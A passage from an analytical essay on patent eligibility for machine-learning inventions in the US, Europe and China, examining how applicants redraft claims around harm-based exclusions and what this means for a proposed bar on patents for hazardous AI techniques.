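Whalen and Zingg say that applicants may have drafted differently, such as by narrowing their claims, but that their data can't show this. There is some support for the other explanations for a fall in rejections. The 2019 results show that examiners can become more lenient, and the changing mix in Technology Center 3600 suggests that they may be examining different inventions. Kesan and Wang also cite work by Colleen Chien and Jiun Ying Wu, who found that after Alice, applicants in the three affected fields abandoned applications more often when they received an eligibility rejection.

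Counting refusals would be a poor way to judge a bar on hazardous AI techniques, because the count would be low whether applicants had stopped seeking such patents or had learned to disguise them.

Some evidence does point to drafting. In 2017 comments to the USPTO, quoted by Whalen and Zingg, Google reported more success with applications that clearly explained a technical solution to a technical problem. Google was describing its own practice, and the quoted passage gives no figures, but the company had little reason to make this up.

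Kesan and Wang's results on overcoming rejections are suggestive too. For business-method applications that had already received one eligibility rejection, Alice multiplied the odds of failing to overcome it by about 15 if the applicant had filed before the decision, and by about 3.4 if the applicant filed afterwards. Applicants can amend the claims during examination but can't add new technical detail to the specification. Those who filed before Alice were limited to what they had already written, whereas later applicants could describe a technical improvement from the start and add it to the claims if needed. The difference is what one would expect if the specification matters for recasting. But the second figure is only weakly significant, few of the newer applications had reached a final decision by 2016, and the change in mix may also affect this comparison. In bioinformatics, the odds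 of failure multiplied by about 13 in both groups.

If this explanation is right, a bar on hazardous AI techniques would probably catch a larger share of applicants who had already filed than of those who filed later. Those who had already filed could rewrite their claims only within what they had disclosed.

Studies of patent text have produced mixed results. Glaser and Gvoth's word counts for IPWatchdog showed longer claims in patents issued after Alice. Patently-O's *The Expanding Patent Document* (2026) examined specifications in 7.6 million applications published between 2005 and early 2025. They grew from about 7,600 words to over 13,000, but the growth was smooth and began well before the decision, without the jump expected around 2014 or 2015 from attorneys adding technical detail. A count of all applications might not reveal a jump in software alone, but the result is still a reason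 not to attribute every long specification since Alice to the decision.

No study found so far compares the claims written for the same invention before and after Alice. Such a study looks feasible because an applicant can file a continuation, a later application that relies on the original specification but has new claims. Researchers could find specifications with one set of claims from before June 2014 and another from after it, then check what the drafter added or removed and whether a competitor could more easily avoid the new version. The shared specification would rule out the possibility that the applicant had switched to a different invention. The sample would lean towards inventions valuable enough for a second application, whose owners have the most reason to pay for careful redrafting.

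## 2019–2026: Machine-learning claims before the US patent office and courts

The AI figures in those studies end in 2016. Since then, the US patent office has become much more willing to allow machine-learning claims than the court that reviews its decisions. In April 2025, the Federal Circuit held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not eligible for a patent. Five months later, the director of the USPTO overruled the office's appeal board, found a claim to a training method eligible, and told examiners to take a similar view. A drafter therefore has to satisfy an examiner instructed to be generous and, perhaps years later, a judge who isn't bound by those instructions.

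### Scheduling with "any suitable" machine learning

Recentive Analytics sued Fox in 2022 over four patents on planning live events and television broadcasts. Two covered event schedules. In the main claim, a user enters details such as venue availability, ticket prices and performers' fees, and chooses what to prioritize, for example attendance or profit. A model trained on past events produces a schedule and revises it when the details change. The other two covered "network maps", which set out which game each local station will show, and claimed the use of machine learning to find the map with the best overall ratings.

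The specifications allowed "any suitable machine learning technique", and one listed neural networks, decision trees, regressions and several others. Drafters like this wording because it stops a competitor from avoiding the patent by switching techniques, but here it also showed the judges that the technique was ordinary.

In *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (full text on FindLaw), Judge Dyk held that applying established machine learning to new data is not enough for patent eligibility, a question the Federal Circuit had never decided. Recentive relied on the repeated training of its model, but its own lawyers had told the trial court that all machine learning involves such training. Recentive also argued that nobody had used machine learning for these jobs before. Dyk answered with the old rule from *Flook* that limiting an abstract idea to one field doesn't make it less abstract.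 Working faster than the people who used to draw up the schedules didn't make the software eligible either.

Dyk also objected that neither the claims nor the specifications described how Recentive had improved anything. The claims named the inputs and the desired result, and left the steps between them to whatever model the user picked.

In *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas* (2025), the patent law professor Dennis Crouch calls these "do it on AI" claims and reads the decision as treating generic machine learning as an abstract idea in itself. The holding, though, is limited to patents that only apply generic machine learning to new data, without disclosing any improvement to the models. The case was also fairly easy, because Recentive conceded at oral argument that its patents didn't claim a way to improve machine learning.

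The decision still casts some doubt on the patent office's own teaching examples. A court could now find that the network-intrusion claim applies a generic neural network to a new field, though the claim has a better chance of surviving than Recentive's because it also includes blocking the malicious traffic.

### DeepMind's claim to learning without forgetting

The AI laboratory DeepMind filed its US application in January 2019, less than two weeks after the patent office issued its guidance on "practical application". The invention addresses catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on one task and then on another often gets much worse at the first. Keeping a separate copy of the network for each task avoids the problem, but ten tasks then need ten sets of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does.

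Claim 1 starts with a model already trained on a first task, and has these steps:

1. Estimate how important each parameter's value is to the first task, using an approximate probability distribution over the values it could have.
2. Obtain training data for a second, different task.
3. Train the model on the second task, with a penalty for changing parameters that matter to the first.

The claim doesn't specify a formula for the penalty. A simple one would multiply a parameter's importance by the square of the change. Moving a parameter of importance 10 by 0.5 would then add a penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, while moving one of importance 0.1 by the same amount would add 0.025. Training would therefore mostly change parameters that matter little to the first task.

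The examiner had rejected the claims only for obviousness. In March 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a panel of the office's appeal board upheld that rejection and, on its own initiative, added another for ineligible subject matter. In their opinions (Bui and Horvath 2025), the judges agreed that the claims were ineligible. They regarded every step of claim 1 as part of a mathematical algorithm, as in *Benson*, and the computers in the related claims as generic. They thought any improvement was to the algorithm, which was itself the abstract idea. In July the panel refused DeepMind's request to reconsider.

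John Squires became director of the USPTO in September and intervened in a subject-matter eligibility case during his first week, according to Dinsmore's *New USPTO Director Immediately Wades into the 101 Subject Matter Eligibility Mess*. He convened a review panel of himself and two senior officials, which threw out the eligibility rejection.

Squires (2025), in *Ex parte Desjardins*, accepted that calculating the probability distribution was mathematics, which DeepMind hadn't disputed, but thought the claim as a whole put the mathematics to practical use. The specification described a model that could learn new tasks without losing old ones, with less storage and a less complex system. Squires found this improvement in the part of the claim about optimizing performance on the second task "while protecting performance" on the first. He considered it an improvement in how the model itself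 operates, relying on *Enfish*, where the Federal Circuit had accepted that software can improve a computer without changing its hardware.

The phrase Squires picked out describes a result, which is what Dyk had objected to in Recentive. But the rest of claim 1 explains how to get the result, by measuring importance and adding the penalty. I think the claim would also have had a good chance in court, since Recentive left room for patents that disclose improvements to the models. Squires didn't discuss Recentive. He did argue that excluding AI inventions as a category would endanger America's lead in the technology, but that policy concern isn't part of the Alice test.

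### The obviousness rejection stayed

DeepMind won on eligibility but didn't get its patent, because Squires left the obviousness rejection in place. For that rejection, the examiner had combined five earlier documents. They included a 2000 article by Rousset and colleagues on avoiding catastrophic forgetting, and a patent application by Mehanna and colleagues on measuring how much each input feature, such as a fact from a user's profile, matters to a model.

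DeepMind objected that a fact about a user is not a parameter, because parameters are internal to the model and training sets their values. The board's majority answered that the specification didn't define "parameters", so the word could reasonably cover a model's inputs. It also relied on another document, by Gordon and colleagues, for the probability calculation. Judge Horvath disagreed and would have reversed the rejection. His result seems better to me, at least on this point, because claim 1 has training determine the parameters' values, and training doesn't determine a user's age.

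The majority's reading does show a drawback of broad wording. Language that covers more of what competitors might do also covers more of what earlier inventors did. The drafter might have avoided this dispute by defining one word.

Squires took the remaining rejection as evidence that novelty, obviousness and adequate disclosure are the proper tools for limiting patents, and that examiners should concentrate on them. IPWatchdog's *Squires’ Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well* (2025) welcomed this. One reader agreed that disclosure was probably the better test for such claims, but pointed out that it takes examiners, who are already under strain, much longer to apply.

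### New instructions for examiners

The office had been moving this way before Squires arrived. In August 2025 Kim sent a reminder about eligibility to the three technology centers that handle most software, where examiners often reject AI claims as ineligible, according to Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Memorandum Reminding Examiners Regarding Subject Matter Eligibility Evaluation* (2025). Kim wrote, among other points, that a step nobody could practically perform in their head is not a mental process. Temple Law School's *Navigating Patent Eligibility in the Age of AI* (2026) gives complex neural network operations as an example of such a step.

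On November 4, 2025, the office made Desjardins precedential, so examiners and the appeal board now have to follow it (USPTO, *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, 2025). Dinsmore counts only one earlier precedential board decision on eligibility, from 2013.

A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added the decision to the examiners' manual. An examiner assessing an alleged improvement now starts by reading the specification and asking whether a skilled person would recognize an improvement in a computer or another technology. The specification doesn't have to state the improvement explicitly if the details make it apparent, but an assertion with no supporting detail doesn't count. The examiner then checks that the claim includes the steps or components that produce the improvement, though the claim doesn't have to mention the improvement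 itself.

Kim described this as consistent with existing practice, and most of it is. One of the two new examples of an acceptable improvement could go further, because it covers better performance of a computer system "based upon adjustments to parameters of a machine learning model" associated with particular tasks. All training adjusts a model's parameters, so a generous examiner could apply the example to a great many claims, even though the Federal Circuit had refused in Recentive to treat ordinary training as an improvement.

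The office also encouraged applicants to submit evidence. On December 4 Squires issued two memos on eligibility declarations, which are sworn or formally declared statements of fact, typically from an expert. According to the USPTO, a declaration might describe the state of the field at the time of filing or explain why the invention is a technological improvement. According to Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance and Updates the MPEP Following Ex Parte Desjardins*, examiners must consider a properly submitted declaration and decide, on all the evidence, whether the claim is more likely eligible or ineligible.

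Squires updated this guidance on April 30, 2026. Glass and Keane (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin*, describe its main conditions. The evidence has to relate to the invention as claimed, and a declaration may not fill gaps in the specification. The office also wants eligibility evidence in a separate document from any testimony on obviousness. It reported that applicants who tried declarations were having success, though Glass and Keane give no figures.

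This should help applicants whose specifications describe a real improvement in terms that an examiner might miss. DeepMind's expert, for instance, could have explained why forgetting was a technical problem and how the penalty reduced it, but couldn't have made up for an application that never described the penalty. The declarations therefore reduce the disadvantage of having filed before a rule change but don't remove it.

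The appeal board soon applied the new approach to business methods, which had fared worst after Alice. In Ex parte Carmody, decided on December 30, 2025, the board reversed an examiner's rejection of claims to an AI-based business method. It agreed that the claims recited an abstract idea, but found that the case resembled Desjardins. Fish & Richardson's *PTAB Reverses § 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework* reports that the board accepted a technical advantage that the applicant itself had stated. That suggests the test is fairly easy to meet, if other panels do the same.

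Fish & Richardson represented DeepMind before the office, so it has some interest in Desjardins being influential. Its *USPTO Adds Desjardins to MPEP Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance* suggests that applicants facing eligibility rejections might keep their applications alive, especially those that describe ways of training models. This is sensible advice if the aim is to get a patent. Haynes Boone's *USPTO's New Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance and Best Practices* is more cautious. The firm agrees that Squires is trying to make AI patents easier to get, but tells drafters to keep their applications and evidence consistent with appeal court decisions.

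### The courts didn't move

In October 2025, Recentive asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear its case. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Declines Tackling Important Machine Learning Patent Case*, the company asked whether the Federal Circuit was ignoring the concern about pre-emption in *Benson*, and whether new applications of machine learning were ineligible unless they improved the model itself.

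Fox waived its right to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court's docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) shows that the Court denied the petition on December 8, three days after Kim's changes to the manual. The Court gave no reasons, as usual, so the denial doesn't endorse *Recentive*, but it leaves the decision standing.

The Federal Circuit kept ruling against patent owners. In February 2026, it upheld a judgment for Amazon because the machine-learning claims asserted against the company were abstract (Mealey's, *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts*, 2026).

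Its most detailed application of Recentive came on July 7, in a dispute about straightening teeth. (Glass and Keane date the decision to July 21. The opinion bears the earlier date, and the later one belongs to a separate ruling between the same companies, the Federal Circuit's *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc* (2026), on appeals from patent office reviews.)

Clear aligners are removable trays that a patient wears in sequence, each moving the teeth a little further. An orthodontist normally checks periodically whether the current aligner fits and the patient is ready for the next. Dental Monitoring has patents on doing these checks from a photograph the patient sends. The company sued Align, which makes Invisalign aligners, over Align's software for remote checks.

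The trial judge ordered a "patent showdown", in which each side chose one claim for an early decision. Dental Monitoring chose claim 14 of its patent on assessing an aligner's shape. In that claim, the patient takes a photograph with a cellphone more than a week after starting treatment. A "deep learning device", trained on over 1,000 labeled images of people wearing aligners, checks for a gap between the aligner and a tooth and determines its size. Align chose a claim from a patent on taking the photographs. In that claim, the software checks whether a picture is good enough and, if not, sends a message that helps the user take a better one, for example by opening their mouth wider.

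In *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc.* (2026), Judge Lourie, writing for three judges, held both claims ineligible. At the first step of the Alice test, he grouped them with the power-grid claims in *Electric Power* as claims to collecting information, analyzing it and displaying the result. Using a neural network didn't change this, and neither did training it on a thousand images of teeth, because training on data from the relevant field is just part of using machine learning.

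Dental Monitoring's best argument was that its software measured the gap at each tooth more precisely and objectively than had been possible before, which would be an advance in orthodontics. Lourie rejected this because claim 14 required only the size of the gap, which orthodontists already judge for themselves, and not such precision. The company might have done better with a claim to measuring the gap in tenths of a millimeter that explained how the network did this from an ordinary phone picture. But competitors could have avoided such a claim more easily, and the company would have needed a specification that supported it.

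At the second step, the main evidence against Dental Monitoring came from its own specification, where the company had written that the deep learning device could be one of many known networks, including some from Google and Microsoft. Dental Monitoring argued under Berkheimer that whether its technology was conventional was a question for trial, but the argument failed because its patents already described the networks as known.

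The claim about taking photographs got rather little separate attention. Helping someone take a usable picture seems more like a technical improvement than sending a report on their teeth. But the software only sends a message and the user does the rest, which puts the claim in much the same position as the alarm in Flook.

The law firm Sterne Kessler concludes that applicants shouldn't describe a model as interchangeable with commercially available networks if the invention lies in the model. Drafters therefore face a tradeoff, because a list of familiar networks helps show that a skilled person could build the invention and supports a broad claim, but is also evidence that the machine learning is generic. Sterne Kessler still regards McRO's claims, with their specific rules, as the example to follow.

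The decision is nonprecedential, so it doesn't bind later panels, and the firm stresses that the court didn't declare all machine-learning patents ineligible. But the court did apply Recentive's rule, which came from a scheduling case, to medical images. European examiners, by contrast, generally accept image classification as a technical purpose.

### Patents that examiners grant and judges cancel

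The USPTO granted all six patents in Recentive and Dental Monitoring in 2020 or later, under the 2019 guidance. Its instructions have since become more generous to applicants. The IPWatchdog article praised Desjardins but predicted that it would have little or no effect on federal court cases, and so far that looks right.

The disagreement could last a long time. When an examiner allows a claim, the applicant has no reason to appeal, so the Federal Circuit will normally review the claim only after the owner has sued someone. Until then, the owner can license the patent or threaten competitors with it, and some of them will pay rather than fund a lawsuit. Strict judges would therefore be a poor substitute for strict examiners in enforcing a bar on hazardous AI techniques, because an owner could use a patent as leverage for years before a court cancelled it.

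### A better training method needs no application

The legal disagreement is narrower than the difference in attitude. Both Dyk and Squires would allow a patent on a better way of training a model, and neither would allow one merely because the applicant had found a new use for an ordinary model. The three main claims fit that pattern:

| | Recentive | Desjardins | Dental Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
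| Use named in the claim | Scheduling events or broadcasts | None | Checking aligners or photographs of teeth |
| Machine learning described | Any suitable technique | Training with a penalty that protects earlier learning | Networks from a list of known ones |
| Who decided | Federal Circuit | Patent office review panel | Federal Circuit |
| Eligible? | No | Yes | No |

DeepMind's claim, the only one that succeeded, names no use. It refers to "a first machine learning task" and a "second, different" one, which could be almost anything. Naming the tasks wouldn't have helped with eligibility, since the improvement was in the training, and would have let competitors use the method freely on other tasks.

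European law gives applicants a reason to name a technical purpose, but an American applicant with a better training method has a good reason not to.

This matters for a rule based on hazard. Suppose one company uses DeepMind's method to teach a programming model to translate poetry, another uses it to teach the same model to break into computer systems, and the model keeps its programming skill in both cases. Both companies would be carrying out claim 1, and an examiner who looked only at the claim couldn't tell that the second use existed. Leaving out the application is good drafting for this kind of invention, so the applicant wouldn't have had to hide anything.

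The examiner would find more in the specification, which usually gives examples of a method's uses. But the benefits that made DeepMind's claim eligible were less forgetting, less storage and a simpler system. None of these depends on what the model learns, so an applicant could describe the technical improvement honestly and completely without discussing a dangerous use.

### The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act

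Congress could settle the disagreement between the office and the courts by replacing the Alice test. The main proposal is the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons reintroduced in May 2025. It would abolish the exclusions that judges have created and put a list in the statute:

- a mathematical formula that isn't part of a process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter;
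- a process that is substantially economic, financial, business, social, cultural or artistic;
- a mental process performed solely in the human mind, or a process that occurs in nature without any human activity;
- an unmodified human gene as it exists in the body;
- an unmodified natural material as it exists in nature.

The bill would exclude these categories only if the applicant claims them "as such", a qualifier the European Patent Convention also uses. It would require examiners and judges to consider the whole claim, and forbid them to discount any part of it for being conventional. That would remove most of the reasoning in Alice's second step. The bill would also write into law Squires's preference for leaving such questions to novelty and obviousness.

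The exception to the second item matters most for software. A business process would remain eligible if nobody could practically perform it without a machine or manufactured article. Mentioning a computer in one step wouldn't be enough, and the bill's findings include a warning against non-essential references to computers.

DeepMind's claim would pass easily because it is a process that uses mathematics rather than a formula on its own. Dental Monitoring's claims would probably pass too, because they have little to do with business or art, and a cellphone and a neural network perform the steps rather than a person's mind.

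Recentive's claims are harder to classify. Scheduling concerts for profit sounds substantially economic, and people used to do it by hand. But the claim requires training a neural network, which nobody could practically do by hand. If "the process" means everything in the claim, Recentive wins. If it means only the scheduling, the neural network looks more like a non-essential reference to a computer. Courts would again have to ask what the applicant really invented, as they did in Flook, although the instruction to read the claim as a whole favors Recentive.

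A drafter could exploit this by adding a machine-learning step to a business method that people could otherwise perform by hand. That might be enough to bring the method within the exception, but Recentive prevents this under current law.

Congress hasn't passed the bill. None of its exclusions depends on whether an invention is dangerous. The abstract-idea exclusion probably now stops some patents on hazardous AI techniques by accident, when applicants claim the techniques too generally. If the bill became law, many of those claims would become eligible, and a bar on hazardous techniques would have to stop them without the abstract-idea exclusion.

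## 1954–2026: Patent exclusions that turn on purpose or harm

Some patent rules depend on what an invention is for or what harm it does, which makes them closer models for a bar on hazardous AI techniques than the software exclusions are. Congress enacted one for nuclear weapons in 1954 and another for tax avoidance in 2011. European patent law has a morality clause, and American courts once applied a similar doctrine but have largely abandoned it. Chinese examiners have had a rule about harmful algorithms since January 2026.

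### One civilian use is enough

Section 151(a) of the Atomic Energy Act bars a patent on any invention "useful solely" in using atomic energy or special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) "in an atomic weapon" (USPTO, *Barred by Atomic Energy Act*, 2022).

The reach of the exclusion depends almost entirely on the word "solely". A triggered spark gap is a very fast high-voltage switch that can fire the detonators in a nuclear weapon. Hospitals use the same kind of switch in machines that break up kidney stones. Suppose an engineer on a weapons program invents a better one and claims a device that uses it to fire the detonators around a plutonium core. The exclusion applies, because that device is useful solely in a weapon. The engineer can avoid the exclusion by claiming only the switch, which a hospital could also use. Leaving out the rest of the device also makes the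 claim broader.

The civilian use would have to be credible. American examiners already disregard throwaway uses, such as serving as a paperweight, when they decide whether an invention is useful, and they would probably do the same when deciding whether a plutonium bomb core has a civilian use.

Congress seems to have expected dual-use inventions. Under section 151(b), a patent gives its owner no rights over the invention's use in atomic weapons. The owner of the switch patent could sue a rival maker of kidney-stone machines but not a contractor that used the switch in atomic weapons.

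The screening procedure is also harder to avoid than the exclusion itself. The USPTO's Licensing and Review staff screen every application, and the office reports any that disclose, or even purport to disclose, an atomic energy invention to the Department of Energy. Reporting depends on the whole application, so rewording the claims doesn't prevent it. Examiners also check later papers for amendments that make an application relate to atomic energy. Only Licensing and Review staff can issue a rejection under the Act.

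A bar on hazardous AI techniques that used the words "useful solely" would cover very few of them. For example, a method of training a model to find software flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix the flaws.

### Safes, stem cells and a fake bowl of juice

The EPO applies Europe's morality clause, Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention, to dual-use inventions almost as if it contained the word "solely". For example, under the EPO's guidelines, examiners don't object to a method of breaking open locked safes, because a locksmith's use of it wouldn't be offensive even though a burglar's would.

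Under the guidelines, if an application like this explicitly mentions the offensive use, the examiner should have the applicant delete the reference. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep offensive material out of official publications. For a hazard bar it would be a bad idea, because it would remove the passage most likely to alert a reader to the danger.

The clause has more force where lawmakers have listed a specific practice. European rules under Article 53(a) exclude the use of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation claimed a culture of embryonic stem cells, but the claim didn't say how to obtain them. The only method known at filing destroyed human embryos. In G 2/06 (2008), the EPO's Enlarged Board held that the exclusion applied anyway, because otherwise avoiding it would be "merely a matter of clever and skilful drafting".

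The U.S. Supreme Court made the same complaint in Flook, but the Enlarged Board could act on it more easily. It could ask whether anyone could have obtained the cells without destroying embryos, a factual question that didn't depend on the claim's wording. The ruling covers only products that, at the filing date, people could make only by the forbidden method. Once somebody publishes another method, later applicants can claim much the same cells, but that takes an advance in biology, which is much harder to produce than new wording.

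American judges once applied a broader doctrine called moral utility. In 1817 Justice Joseph Story told a jury that an invention was not "useful" if it injured society's morals, as a new way to poison people would. Courts later used the doctrine against patents on gambling machines and products designed to deceive buyers.

*Juicy Whip v. Orange Bang* (1999) shows how little of it remains. Some drinks machines keep the finished drink in a clear bowl, which attracts customers but lets bacteria grow. Others mix syrup and water for each serving. Juicy Whip's machine mixed each serving but also had a clear bowl of liquid on top, so that customers would think their drink came from it. The trial court held the patent invalid because the invention was meant to deceive people. The Federal Circuit reversed, reasoning that making one product look like another is a useful benefit in itself, as with imitation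 diamonds. The court thought other agencies should protect consumers from deception.

Juicy Whip had written the false impression into its claim, so an examiner had nothing to uncover. After this decision, American applicants have little reason to disguise an unsavory purpose.

### Treating tax strategies as already known

By 2011 the USPTO had granted well over a hundred patents on ways of saving tax. One covered putting stock options into a trust so that their growth would pass to heirs with little gift tax. The patent's owner had sued an insurance executive for using the plan. Tax advisers worried that people would need a license to follow the tax code.

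Section 14 of the America Invents Act, a 2011 overhaul of patent law, deems any strategy for "reducing, avoiding, or deferring tax liability" to be "insufficient to differentiate a claimed invention from the prior art", even if nobody had thought of it before. The examiner treats the strategy as already public and asks whether anything else in the claim is new and non-obvious. This test resembles the COMVIK approach, with tax strategies in place of non-technical features. Section 14 doesn't make inventions that use these strategies ineligible.

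A hypothetical claim covers a computer system that finds shares that have lost value, sells them to offset a taxable gain, and buys a similar fund the same day. An investor who paid $50,000 for shares now worth $42,000 gets an $8,000 loss to set against other gains and keeps roughly the same investment. Without the tax strategy, the claim covers a computer that stores prices and places trades, which is not new. The applicant couldn't fix this by rewriting the claim as a method or a storage medium.

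A drafter could avoid the word "tax" by claiming a "return-based exchange of correlated assets". An examiner would probably still recognize the tax purpose, because selling a fund and buying nearly the same one that day makes little sense otherwise. The steps of a training method like DeepMind's reveal much less about its use.

The statute exempts software used solely to prepare tax returns and other filings. It also exempts software used solely for financial management, to the extent that it is severable from any tax strategy or leaves taxpayers and their advisers free to use the strategy. So the applicant in the example could still patent a faster way of tracking share prices, as long as others could carry out the same trades with their own software.

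The word "solely" works against the applicant in section 14 because it limits the exceptions. A tax-return program that also recommends ways to lower next year's bill loses the exception for that part. The Atomic Energy Act uses "solely" to limit the exclusion itself, so an invention with one additional use falls outside it.

There seems to be no study of what applicants did next. One would be hard to interpret, because less than three years later Alice gave examiners another reason to refuse tax-planning claims. A fall in such patents after 2014 could be due to either rule.

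### China's rule for algorithms

Article 5 of China's patent law denies patents to inventions that break the law, offend social morality or harm the public interest. The exclusion has been narrower in practice. In *不授予专利权的申请、实用性*, a public lecture for the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), 王 explained that an invention isn't excluded because people might abuse it, or because the law merely forbids its exploitation. The exclusion covers gambling machines and counterfeiting equipment, but not military weapons or medical poisons.

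In *Analysing China's stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications*, Xu (2026) writes that examiners applying the part about breaking the law used to ask mainly whether the product or method was itself a crime or led directly to one.

CNIPA's revised examination guidelines, *国家知识产权局关于修改《专利审查指南》的决定* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026 and go further for AI. (China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* contains an English translation.) An application involving algorithms or business methods now fails if its data collection, label management, rule setting, recommendations or similar steps contain anything that breaks the law, offends social morality or harms the public interest. The examiner therefore checks the individual steps as well as the overall purpose.

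The guidelines give two examples of claims that examiners should refuse.

The first is a system for selling mattresses in a shopping mall. A camera on the display captures customers' faces, software identifies them, and a server works out which mattresses they really prefer. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, anyone installing such equipment in a public place must need it for public safety and post a clear notice, and can use the images for other purposes only with each person's separate consent. Selling mattresses doesn't serve public safety, the customers evidently don't know they are being identified, and the application doesn't show that the data collection is lawful.

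The other is a method of building a model that driverless cars use when they can't avoid a collision. The claim starts with records of past incidents, including the car's speed, the distance and movement of obstacles, and the gender and age of pedestrians. A deep-learning model trains on these records, with the path each vehicle took as the output, and then chooses a path in a real emergency. CNIPA considers the method contrary to social morality because it would use gender and age to choose whom to protect and whom to hit, although all lives have equal value. CNIPA adds that the method would reinforce prejudice and make people worry about road safety.

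The mattress example seems to extend the older practice. Marketing mattresses is legal, and an applicant might have argued that the law forbids only one way of operating the system. The example suggests that this argument would now fail if the application describes only the unlawful way.

Examiners can also consult the specification "where necessary". *知识产权南湖快讯* (2025), a newsletter from 中南财经政法大学知识产权研究中心, reprints CNIPA's explanation that Article 5 applies to the whole application and that examiners therefore need to consider the claims and the specification together. A drafter can't avoid the rule just by moving an objectionable feature out of the claims.

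### Compliance by recital

The mattress applicant could fix the problem by adding a notice and a screen that asks for consent before the camera starts. If the claim included those steps, the patent would cover only shops that ask for consent, and the rule would have achieved its purpose.

But the consent steps may not need to be in the claim. Xu advises applicants to describe how they get consent, and notes that these details can go in the specification's examples. *China's Revised Patent Examination Guidelines for AI* (Gray, 2026) recommends that every AI-related specification include a short statement about lawful data, anonymization and controls against discrimination.

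If examiners accept a bare recital, the mattress claim could stay as it was. It would cover a shop that films its customers secretly as well as one that asks them first. The owner would have to obey the privacy law with or without the rule. It isn't clear yet how much weight examiners will give a bare recital, and an examiner might reasonably ask for the consent step to be in the claim.

### From "wager" to "input"

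At least one applicant had already drafted around Article 5 by changing the specification. CCPIT Patent & Trademark Law Office's *Playing On Words?* (2021) describes an application for a "hybrid gaming system". Gambling is a crime in China, and in the original text players funded their accounts by credit card and bet from them.

The applicant replaced "gambling", "wager" and "roulette machine" with "gaming machine", "bet" and "roulette wheel". The examiner still refused the application, saying it was in essence an online gambling system. The applicant then deleted "lottery" and "coupons", changed "wager" and "bet" to "input", and replaced a statement that players could redeem points for prizes with one that they could get points. Over its three rounds of amendments, the applicant also removed the passages about credit cards and cash.

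A reexamination panel reversed the refusal on August 1, 2017, the date given in Newton Media's *Gaming patents*. The panel accepted the amended application as a social game that had nothing to do with money, since players could no longer exchange their points for cash or prizes.

CCPIT Patent & Trademark Law Office thinks the amendments confined the patent to games played for fun. That may be right if a court would hold the applicant to what it deleted. But the panel remarked that the terms "account balance", "credit" and "ante" weren't limited to money, which suggests they could still include it. A casino could run the same software and sell the points separately.

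This is the clearest real example here of recasting a claim to avoid a rule based on harm, and it required no new technology. However, it is only one case, and it predates the new guidelines. The first examiner still recognized gambling under the new vocabulary, and the panel disagreed only after the applicant had removed the money.

### "Obstacle attributes"

Much the same could happen to the driverless-car claim. Suppose the applicant replaces "the gender and age of pedestrians" with "one or more obstacle attributes" and leaves the rest alone. The result probably depends on what the specification contains. (There don't seem to be any published decisions applying the new rule yet, so these are predictions.)

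| Attributes named in the specification | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Gender and age | Refused under Article 5 |
| None | Refused for inadequate disclosure |
| Size, speed and type of obstacle | Passes Article 5, though the applicant may have to narrow the claim |

In the first version, the examiner consults the specification and finds out what "attributes" means.

The second version conflicts with the new disclosure duties. An applicant who builds or trains a model must generally describe its necessary modules, layers or connections, and the steps and parameters needed for training. An applicant who applies a model to a particular field must explain how the model fits the field and how its inputs relate to its outputs. In CNIPA's example, an applicant claimed a method for predicting cancer from blood tests and a photograph of the face, but didn't explain which of the dozens of blood measurements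 mattered, show a link between faces and most cancers, or provide any data on accuracy. The specification was therefore inadequate, and so would be one for a car that makes decisions from unnamed attributes.

The duties aren't extreme, though. In another example, the applicant added a standard component to a face-recognition network and didn't have to specify where it went, because a skilled person would know that it works anywhere in the network.

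The third version contains nothing immoral, but the specification might not support a term as broad as "attributes". Under the general guidelines, CNIPA's *专利审查指南* (2024), a broad term is acceptable only if a skilled person could reasonably predict that the alternatives it covers would work too. For example, a claim to influencing "matter" with high-frequency electricity fails if the applicant describes only removing dust from gas. So the examiner might require the applicant to name size, speed and type in the claim.

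The applicant would lose very little by doing that. A Chinese claim that uses a word like "comprising" normally covers methods with additional features. A rival whose model used size, speed, type, gender and age would still infringe, and the applicant would have an exclusive right over the version CNIPA wanted to refuse.

The drafter could also choose attributes that stand in for the forbidden ones. A model given a pedestrian's height can distinguish most young children from adults. A model trained on camera images might learn to distinguish age and gender without anyone labeling either.

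In Xu's view, a system that labels people as suspects because of their skin tone, region or clothing would violate the rule, but one that does so by analyzing their facial muscles and comparing them with a database would be acceptable. The outcome can therefore depend heavily on the stated input, even though the difference might matter little to a person stopped by the police. Xu is one attorney writing in a sponsored article, but applicants will follow this kind of advice.

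### Counting ships instead of fruit

China's new guidelines do make it harder to recast a known technique as an invention by giving it a new purpose. In another example, the applicant trains a model on labeled pictures to count ships at sea. An earlier document describes the same steps for counting fruit on a tree. Ships and fruit look different, but the applicant hadn't changed the model or the training to deal with that, so the claim has no inventive step.

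In the contrasting example, a claim to a network that grades scrap steel by size from pictures of jumbled heaps does have an inventive step. An earlier network sorted scrap steel by type, but the applicant rearranged the network's layers to pick out edges and textures in the heaps. The change made the grading more accurate, and nothing in the earlier work suggested it.

Applying a model to a new object can still help a patent claim if it leads to other changes. *From Faces To Football Fields* (Ho, 2025) describes a ByteDance application for a model that finds key points in a picture, such as the corner of a goalpost. The examiner refused it because earlier models did something similar with faces. ByteDance then specified that the object included a sports field and that the model was trained on images of that object. The reexamination panel accepted the claim because the earlier models screened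 out poor pictures of faces, while ByteDance's output could be used to match the same field across several pictures.

For a hazard bar, this means that an applicant couldn't patent a well-known dangerous technique by naming a harmless object, though a well-known technique isn't patentable under any description. Someone with a new training method isn't affected, because they already have an inventive step, like the scrap-steel applicant with the new arrangement of layers.

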